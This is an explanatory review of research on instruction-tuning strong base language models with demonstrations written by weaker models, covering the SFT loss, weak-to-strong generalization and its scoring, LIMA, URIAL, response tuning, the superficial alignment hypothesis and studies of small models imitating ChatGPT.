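# Instruction-tuning strong base models on demonstrations written by weaker models

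## Base models, demonstrations and what counts as a weaker teacher

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a large language model from a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers collect requests, pair each one with a good answer, and train the model to produce similar answers. People wrote the early collections, but language models now write a large share of them, usually with a strong model writing for a smaller or newer one. The effect of training a strong model on a weaker model's answers is less obvious. The strong model might learn only the manner of an assistant and fill in its own knowledge, or it might also learn the weaker model's mistakes.

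### The same instruction, before and after tuning

A base model has only been pretrained. Pretraining has the model predict each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the tokens before it, and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This process does not distinguish instructions to be carried out from other text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes base models as treating instructions as text to complete. A tuned model has been trained further on instructions with answers.

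In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and to a tuned model of the same size, Tülu 3 405B. The base model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The tuned model wrote two sentences, one naming Bush and one giving his dates in office. Both outputs contain the right name, so the tuned model's advantage on this prompt is in formatting the answer and stopping after it.

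*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows similar pairs of outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, and InstructGPT, a tuned version of it. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts what would come next if the request appeared on a random web page.

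These pairs need careful interpretation because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to bring out the contrast. They report that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so one bad completion is poor evidence that a base model lacks an ability. The tuned models in both sets of examples had also gone through reinforcement learning after their training on written answers. Lambert shows the effect of training on written answers alone in a small exercise with a one-billion-parameter base model. At the start, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers to the same prompts and ends them properly.

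The term "base model" has also become less precise. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that more and more mainstream models are trained on some instruction data before instruction tuning begins. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) states that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained partly on other models' outputs. Such a model's training data may already contain many examples of the assistant's format, which should make the format easier to elicit.

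### What a demonstration is and what the loss rewards

A demonstration is an instruction paired with a written answer that the model is trained to reproduce. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives some short examples, including a restaurant review with an instruction to judge its sentiment and the answer "Positive", an English sentence with its French translation, and an article with its summary. Demonstrations for a general assistant often run to several paragraphs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts.

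Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training that uses these pairs. It keeps the pretraining objective and changes the data. Write x for an instruction, y for its answer, θ for the model's parameters and N for the number of demonstrations. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the demonstrations. This is the average negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the instruction and on the answer so far:

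log p_θ(y | x) = Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole answer has probability 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the middle token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss drops to about 0.55. Many implementations average over tokens instead of over answers, which changes the weight of long answers but little else. The instruction's tokens are excluded from the loss, so the model is trained to write answers rather than requests. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models for reasoning, also describes this exclusion.

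The loss does not depend on whether a demonstration is accurate. If a demonstration gives the wrong year for a battle, raising the probability of that year lowers the loss, even if the model previously favoured the right one. Copying the demonstration's polite opening, numbered steps and length also lowers the loss. If the trained model learns the good format without the bad content, something other than the loss must account for the difference.

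### Weaker by which measure

The teacher is the model that writes the demonstrations, and the student is the model that trains on them. A weak demonstration is one written by a teacher less capable than its student. Researchers rank capability by number of parameters, amount of computation used in pretraining, or scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). These measures mostly rank models the same way within one family, but they can give very different rankings across families or between base and tuned models.

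In the clearest case, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that human raters preferred the outputs of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The raters therefore judged the better assistant to be a model more than 100 times smaller. Even at equal size, which model is weaker can depend on the test. Raters preferred tuned models to GPT-3, but the tuning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text back into the training reduced these losses, but the tuned model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the benchmarks.

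Specialisation also makes it unclear which model is weaker. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives an illustrative example in which a small "weak" teacher, already fine-tuned for a task, starts with 70% accuracy, ahead of a larger student at 60%. The student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels.

Almost any tuned model looks better than a base model when the test is a conversation, so a small chatbot may beat a large base model despite having far less knowledge. The most useful sense of "weaker" therefore compares the teacher's score with the score the student could reach on the same test after training on good demonstrations.

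### Strong models that beat their weak supervisors

The best-known experiment with weak teachers comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a strong base model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, errors included. They also fine-tuned the same strong model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling. They ran this on 22 language datasets with two possible answers per question, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. In nearly every pairing the student scored higher than its teacher, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. They attribute it to elicitation, meaning that the strong model need not learn a new skill from the labels if they can get it to use one it already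 has.

The students generally fell short of the ceiling, by an amount that depended on the task. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level teacher, training on the weak labels typically closed about half of the gap on the language datasets. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap on chatbot preferences, and the smallest teachers produced almost no gain on chess. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's label, raised the share closed on the language datasets to nearly 80%, but no method worked in every setting.

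A label in these experiments is a yes or a no, one chess move, or a preference, and can only be right or wrong. A demonstration is a whole text, and SFT trains on its tone, layout, order of steps and claims together. A weak model's demonstration can therefore be bad in one respect and good in another. For example, a maths solution with a slip in the last line may still be a good example of how to set out a solution. It is hard to say in advance whether this makes weak demonstrations safer or more harmful than weak labels. Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks to future work, so their experiments did not test this.

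### Keeping score

Burns and colleagues measured success as performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 40 on a test, the student trained on the teacher's demonstrations scores 55, and the same strong model trained on good demonstrations scores 70. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and the strong model's, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

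Suppose someone gives the strong base model a decent prompt with a few worked examples, without training it on weak demonstrations, and it scores 60. This score is the prompted baseline.

| Model | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 40 | 0 |
| Strong student after weak demonstrations | 55 | 0.50 |
| Strong model with a prompt only | 60 | 0.67 |
| Strong model after good demonstrations (ceiling) | 70 | 1.00 |

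The student scores 15 points higher than its teacher but 5 points lower than the base model it was tuned from. PGR reflects only the improvement over the teacher.

The prompted baseline matters most for the strongest students. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that prompting with five examples did poorly for most model sizes but became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest models. Prompting also narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the large InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-example prompt 71% of the time. Some later work does report the missing figure, the untrained student's score. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak teachers, lists it beside the scores of the teacher, the trained student and the ceiling.

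PGR can exceed 100%, because the ceiling is a score obtained with one particular training set and a student can beat it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports PGR rising from 7% to 120% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervising a 70-billion-parameter one. If both figures use the same teacher and ceiling, the gap between teacher and ceiling was under six points, so a moderate gain in accuracy produced a very large rise in PGR. Xiao and Zhu's version of the formula replaces negative values with zero, so a student that fell below its teacher gets the same score as one that matched it.

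A study of weak demonstrations needs to compare the student with the teacher, the ceiling and the prompted baseline. If the student is a tuned model that already follows instructions, the baseline is its score before retraining. That baseline is usually harder to beat, because the model already has the assistant's format that a base model could learn from even a mediocre teacher, and retraining can still make it lose content.

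### Two predictions

A strong model trained on a weaker model's demonstrations may learn only how an assistant answers, or it may also learn to answer as badly as its teacher. Which of these happens bears on whether human-written examples can still train models well once the models surpass the people writing them, because those people will then be the weaker teachers.

One prediction is that the student will finish near its own ceiling, because SFT uses so little computation compared with pretraining. By the figures of Ouyang and colleagues, fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took about 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) accordingly describes InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning mostly selects a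 format, implies the same prediction. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical version in which the teacher supplies an easy, specialised skill and the student keeps a hard, general one from pretraining.

The rival prediction is that the student's performance falls towards its teacher's, because the loss rewards imitation. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The same theoretical work also allows for this, since too much training on the teacher's data can make the student forget the hard skill. In the worked example, the student would score above 60 and close to 70 under the first prediction, and fall towards 40 under the second.

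## The claim that instruction tuning teaches format rather than knowledge

The main reason to expect a strong student to perform near the limit of its own abilities, even with a weak teacher, is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *LIMA*. In their view, what a model knows and can do comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. A base model also picks up many ways of writing from its training text, and the role of alignment is to show it which of them to use with people. Alignment here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, tuning makes a helpful answer the usual continuation of a question, and the facts in that answer come from pretraining.

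The definition does not mention the quality of the demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues instead inferred from it that a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and set out to test this.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The researchers made their model, LIMA (for "Less Is More for Alignment"), by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. They used 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in total, and no reinforcement learning. Of the demonstrations, 750 came from community websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied requests, with answers in the consistent voice of a helpful assistant.

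Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback. These figures include ties, so they overstate how often LIMA won. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

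Alpaca 65B is LLaMA 65B trained on demonstrations written by DaVinci003. DaVinci003 counts as a weak teacher here because LIMA shows that LLaMA 65B can outperform it after training on good demonstrations. Alpaca 65B lost to LIMA by a wider margin than DaVinci003 did, so there is no sign that the student overtook its teacher. However, the raters never compared Alpaca 65B with DaVinci003 directly, and Alpaca's poor showing may come from the format of its demonstrations, which tend to have a plain style.

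A dialogue experiment supports the hypothesis more cleanly. LIMA's demonstrations each contain one request and one answer, and the model trained on them failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 live conversations. The researchers then added 30 multi-turn dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The added dialogues most likely taught the model how a conversation goes, since so few examples can hardly have taught it much about the world.

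Zhou and colleagues also tested worse data. They trained one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers, then had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each model's answers from 1 to 6. The model trained on unfiltered answers scored about half a point lower. The difference could come from content or format, because the filters selected for both. They kept answers with high votes, which are presumably more often correct, and removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. Making the filtered training set up to 16 times larger brought no improvement, which fits the idea that a model has little left to learn once it has the format.

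### Prompting a base model into an assistant

If tuning only selects a format, a prompt should be able to do the same. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, after examining which tokens tuning changes. They had the tuned Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned Llama-2-7B the same request and answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the tuned model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lowest were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

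Agreement this high does not show that tuning is simple. The base model chose each token after an opening that the tuned model had written, which already pointed towards a good answer. A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak engine may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated.

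Lin and colleagues' better evidence is a prompt called URIAL. It consists of general instructions for an assistant and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in total, and involves no training. The example answers typically open by engaging with the question, go through numbered points and close with a short summary. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful requests. These are the averages over all six aspects:

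| Base model | Bare prompt | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt beat the developer's own tuning. The styling of the examples mattered a great deal, since Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when the prompt used ordinary ones. Tuning on thousands of demonstrations from a weak teacher therefore has to do better than a prompt with three good ones. The result is less informative about hard content, because Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those with URIAL, remained weaker than OpenAI's on maths, coding and technical subjects.

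### Training without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues used a variant of instruction tuning called response tuning, which replaces every instruction x with an empty string. The model trains on good answers without the requests behind them, so training raises p(y), the probability of the answer alone, instead of p(y | x).

They applied response tuning to Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the LIMA data. They compared each model with an instruction-tuned version of itself on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges pairs of answers. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

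Response tuning works because base models already match answers to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to an instruction's own answer with the probability it assigned to a good answer to a different instruction. Base Llama-2-7B ranked the right answer higher 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. A base model can rank the two correctly and still produce neither if it assigns a higher probability to text that isn't an answer. Response tuning raises the probability of answers in general, so the model's existing ranking determines which answer it produces. The same mechanism could protect a strong student from a weak teacher's errors, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test this because they used LIMA's good answers.

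Llama-2-7B was also trained on answers that would be wrong for most requests. Training only on solutions to grade-school maths problems gave a win rate of 23.7%, compared with 22.9% for poems, 16.9% for short Python programs and 14.6% for recipes. The model trained only on poems would still write a recipe when asked for one. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which had a win rate of 2.1% and answered almost everything with a chess game.

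The maths solutions end with four hash marks and a number, and the model trained on them ended most of its answers that way, whatever the subject. A student model may well pick up a weak teacher's formatting in the same way.

Even hand-written rules produced some instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues combined the base Llama-2-7B model with three rules that made an answer more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repetition and shifted the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Without further training, this combination won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. The rules contain no knowledge that could help answer a question. Instruction data in pretraining could explain some of these results, and it can't be ruled out for Llama-2-7B. However, OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and its results were similar.

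Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, trained base models without instructions or answers. They split each of 80,000 web texts in two, had a chat model write a new second half, and trained the base models to produce it from the first half. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, Mistral-7B rose from 3.73 to 7.29, while its developer's first tuned version scored 6.84. Llama-3-70B rose from 2.71 to 8.18. Training on the original second halves brought no gain, so the improvement must come from something in the way chat models write.

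The choice of chat model made some difference. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 3.88 to 4.59 when Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the continuations, to 4.93 with GPT-3.5 and to 5.12 with GPT-4 Turbo. Scores did not rise consistently with model size within Anthropic's Claude 3 family, and Mistral-7B did slightly better with the smallest model's text than with the largest's. Xie and colleagues note that GPT-4 may also give higher scores to models trained on its own writing. None of these chat models was clearly weaker than Llama-2-7B, so the comparison shows only that better teachers can help.

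### Where a thousand examples fall short

Almost all of this evidence consists of preferences or grades for open-ended answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that such tests mostly reward changes of style. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100 to 10,000 examples, with a lower maximum for smaller datasets, and measured accuracy on maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions.

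Accuracy kept rising with more data, roughly following a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curves show no early plateau like the one Zhou and colleagues found with ChatGPT's grades.

In a comparison at equal cost, Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on 1,000 LIMA examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the GSM8K problems 84.4% of the time. The judge favoured the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, but its strong preference for the much less accurate model on GSM8K casts doubt on the win rates and grades used to support the hypothesis. Human raters made a similar mistake when researchers trained small models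 to imitate ChatGPT.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by error type. Formatting improved with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as expected under the hypothesis, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. The reasoning ability could still have been there all along, with more examples only making the model use it more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this reading, and rising scores alone cannot rule it out.

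Learning facts from after pretraining is harder to explain in that way. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that postdate Llama-3-8B's training data and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify and who that artist's father is. Before training on the events, the base model correctly answered 8% of the direct questions and 12% of the two-step questions. Afterwards, it correctly answered 65% and 37%. A version first trained on multi-step questions that contained no recent news improved from 32% and 27% to 81% and 55%.

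The direct questions were in the training data, so those scores measure memorisation, and the 32% suggests that some answers were guessable. Zhou and colleagues had also written "almost entirely", which leaves room for a few new facts. Even so, the experiment shows that SFT can teach content, presumably including false facts as well as true ones. However, a weak teacher's errors will often contradict something the student learned in pretraining, whereas the news items mostly did not.

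### How much of tuning is superficial

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a vector, and a final matrix turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a base model except this matrix, then adjusted it until the model's token probabilities came as close as possible to those of the tuned version. They count whatever this recovers as superficial, because adjusting the final matrix can restyle the output but cannot change how the earlier layers process the text.

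| Test and model | Base | Output layer adjusted | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The adjusted layer removed toxic and harmful responses as completely as full tuning did. Chen and colleagues report that, on average, it recovered 58% of full tuning's gain in maths and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are factual and informative. The fully tuned models had also gone through reinforcement learning, so demonstrations don't account for all of the remaining gain.

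In one of their examples, adjusting the output layer corrected the base model's method but not its final sum. The problem is to find the total cost of some pastries, which is $204 + $160 + $330. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the adjusted layer, it worked out all three amounts correctly but gave the total as $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. The two totals differ by one digit, so the error would barely change a count of matching tokens.

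Chen and colleagues also transferred the superficial part from a small model to a larger one, using a version that works on token scores. An adjustment learned from Llama-2-7B-chat raised base Llama-2-13B from 6.6% to 16.8% on maths and from 23% to 55% on TruthfulQA, so a weaker model's style can help a stronger model. On maths, though, the larger model still scored below the small chat model's 23.0%.

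### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

Part of the dispute arises because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions, so the same result can count for or against the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition based on the length of computer programs.

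They begin with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school maths the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

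C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Such a program would presumably be very long, because it would have to deal with both English and arithmetic. The next step is to give the program free use of a pretrained model with parameters θ. The shortest program now has length C(T_δ | θ), and the saving is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a short program is enough to get high performance from a pretrained model on many complex tasks of practical interest.

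Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that train the model on a little data, add a small set of parameters to it or give it a prompt. Each program's length includes its script and the compressed data, parameters or prompt, but not standard software libraries. Program length provides a common unit for results like LIMA's and URIAL's, which once looked like separate arguments for the hypothesis.

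Some of the programs are tiny. On GSM8K, none of the three base models scored above 29.6% unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions such as a minimum word count, required much larger programs of slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

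The base models also needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its maximum on GSM8K. After the developers' own tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. On this account, tuning greatly shortens the program needed to use an ability that was already accessible. Tuning also raised the maximum score, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, although the tuning data included that benchmark's training set.

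The definition largely answers Raghavendra and colleagues' objection because it makes the performance level part of the claim. A model can reach a good score with a short program and still need far more information to reach its best. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also question Chen and colleagues' test. They found that retraining only the output layer gave longer programs and lower accuracy than other methods, so failure with that method does not show that the model lacks the ability.

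This definition makes the hypothesis measurable but does not fully settle what the hypothesis claims. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for tuning to count as superficial, and they see no principled way to choose one. They also cannot estimate C(T_δ) without a pretrained model, so the information in the model remains unmeasured. The definition leaves a further gap for weak teachers because it concerns the best short program, and training on a particular set of weak demonstrations may be a poor program.

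### What each version predicts for weak demonstrations

If the strong version of the hypothesis is right, tuning teaches format and almost nothing else, so a teacher's content errors should hardly matter. The student should finish close to its ceiling, because weak and good demonstrations differ mainly in content that it does not learn. Correcting the errors or switching to an even weaker teacher that writes in the same format should change little. Raghavendra and colleagues' maths results limit this version, since the subject matter of 1,000 examples made a difference of more than 30 points. The strong version is more plausible for open-ended conversation, where format accounts for more of the score.

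The training loss gives a reason to doubt the strong version of the claim, and also the best argument for it. Suppose a demonstration contains a wrong year to which the student gives a probability of 0.001, while it gives the right year 0.9. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' compression scheme, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the wrong year takes about 10 bits and the right one would take about 0.15. The wrong year therefore has a high loss, and training pushes the student strongly towards an error it would not have made. An unfamiliar format also has a high loss at first, but the student soon learns it because every demonstration repeats it. Errors that differ from one demonstration to the next take longer to learn. A short training run might therefore transfer the format without most of the errors, while a long run, or a teacher that makes the same mistake every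 time, would transfer both.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is only that the base model already has the needed ability. A given set of demonstrations might not bring that ability out, and training could even suppress it. In a small example from Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the developer's tuned version of the same model answered that it had not. They also cite larger losses in Llama-13B after SFT on Self-Instruct, a set of machine-written demonstrations. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.5 to 30.3, and its coding score fell from 26.6 to 13.4.

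A lower score after tuning can mean that the model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. Chen and colleagues' work on safety shows that behaviour can change drastically with little change in knowledge. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless-looking data raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96% but barely changed its MMLU accuracy. Attaching the superficial part they had extracted earlier reduced the rate to 8%. If weak demonstrations suppress an ability in a similar way, a good prompt or a few good demonstrations should restore it, whereas rebuilding an erased ability would take much more data.

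The two versions also have different implications for retraining a model that has already been instruction-tuned. If the strong version is right, demonstrations from a weaker model should do little harm, because the tuned model will not learn their content. If the weaker version is right, the same demonstrations could improve a base model but damage a tuned model of the same size, which has little left to learn about format.

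## What happened when small models imitated ChatGPT

If tuning teaches format and little else, a small model trained on a much better model's answers should pick up that model's style but not its knowledge. Many developers ran a version of this experiment in early 2023 by fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Some reported that these imitation models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims and found that imitation models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy.

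### Broad and targeted imitation

The researchers started with three base models: the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They trained these models on two kinds of data.

Broad imitation aims to copy everything ChatGPT does. To train models this way, Gudibande and colleagues collected about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained on subsets ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The requests varied widely, but few asked for facts. In a manual check of 50 ShareGPT requests, 16% were general questions.

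Targeted imitation is an attempt to copy one skill. The researchers chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, such as when the Los Angeles Dodgers last won the World Series. They took ten question-answer pairs from its validation set, repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them, chosen at random, and asked it for similar pairs. This produced 6,000 new pairs with answers of a few words each.

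"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested the imitation models on Natural Questions, MMLU and the programming tasks in HumanEval. About 70 crowd workers also compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The prompts included no coding because crowd workers could not review it reliably.

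### High ratings and flat benchmarks

The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This is a striking result for a 13-billion-parameter model whose base version often failed to follow instructions at all.

After broad imitation, however, accuracy on all three benchmarks either stayed flat or fell below the base model's, and more imitation data did not help. The workers' ratings also levelled off as the data grew, but using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

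On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the two kinds of imitation had opposite effects:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted question-answer pairs | 22 | 27 |

Targeted imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT, and 5 points of the smaller model's 14-point gap. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT does. They argue that imitation data about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not be expected to close a gap in general knowledge.

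It is less clear that the table measures knowledge. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that replies in chatty paragraphs can lose points even when its answer contains the right fact. The researchers attribute the declines to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Where scores rose, much of the improvement probably came from learning to reply with a short, direct answer, since the 6,000 pairs can hardly have contained the answers to most of the test questions. The effect of format also depends on how many worked examples the prompt included, which the paper gives as three in the text and zero in the table's caption.

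### How style misled the raters

To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second sample from ChatGPT, which gives a rough upper limit on how similar the answers could be.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA base | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
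| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The model's tone stopped improving within 20 million tokens, and by 150 million the model used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. None of these measures depends on whether an answer is correct.

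In one example, the prompt is a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT's answer and the imitation model's both open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's includes the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, which is false because REINFORCE has no critic. A worker who has never studied reinforcement learning would have to look this up to notice the error, and a confident tone gives them no reason to check.

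GPT-4 followed the same trends as the crowd workers when it judged the answers, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Raghavendra and colleagues later found that GPT-4o preferred the less accurate of two maths models, which fits this pattern. One way to separate the influence of style from that of accuracy is to change an answer's style and keep its mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of language models as judges, includes prompts that tell a model to make an answer more concise or less varied in vocabulary without correcting factual errors.

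Imitating ChatGPT's style also made the models less toxic, because they learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests. For a developer who already has a capable base model and wants it to respond like an assistant, imitation is useful and inexpensive.

### Distillation from reasoning models

Gudibande and colleagues ran their experiments when LLaMA was among the best open base models. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, has since become routine. Lambert says one of its two common uses is transferring specific skills, such as mathematical reasoning or coding. This is targeted imitation on a much larger scale.

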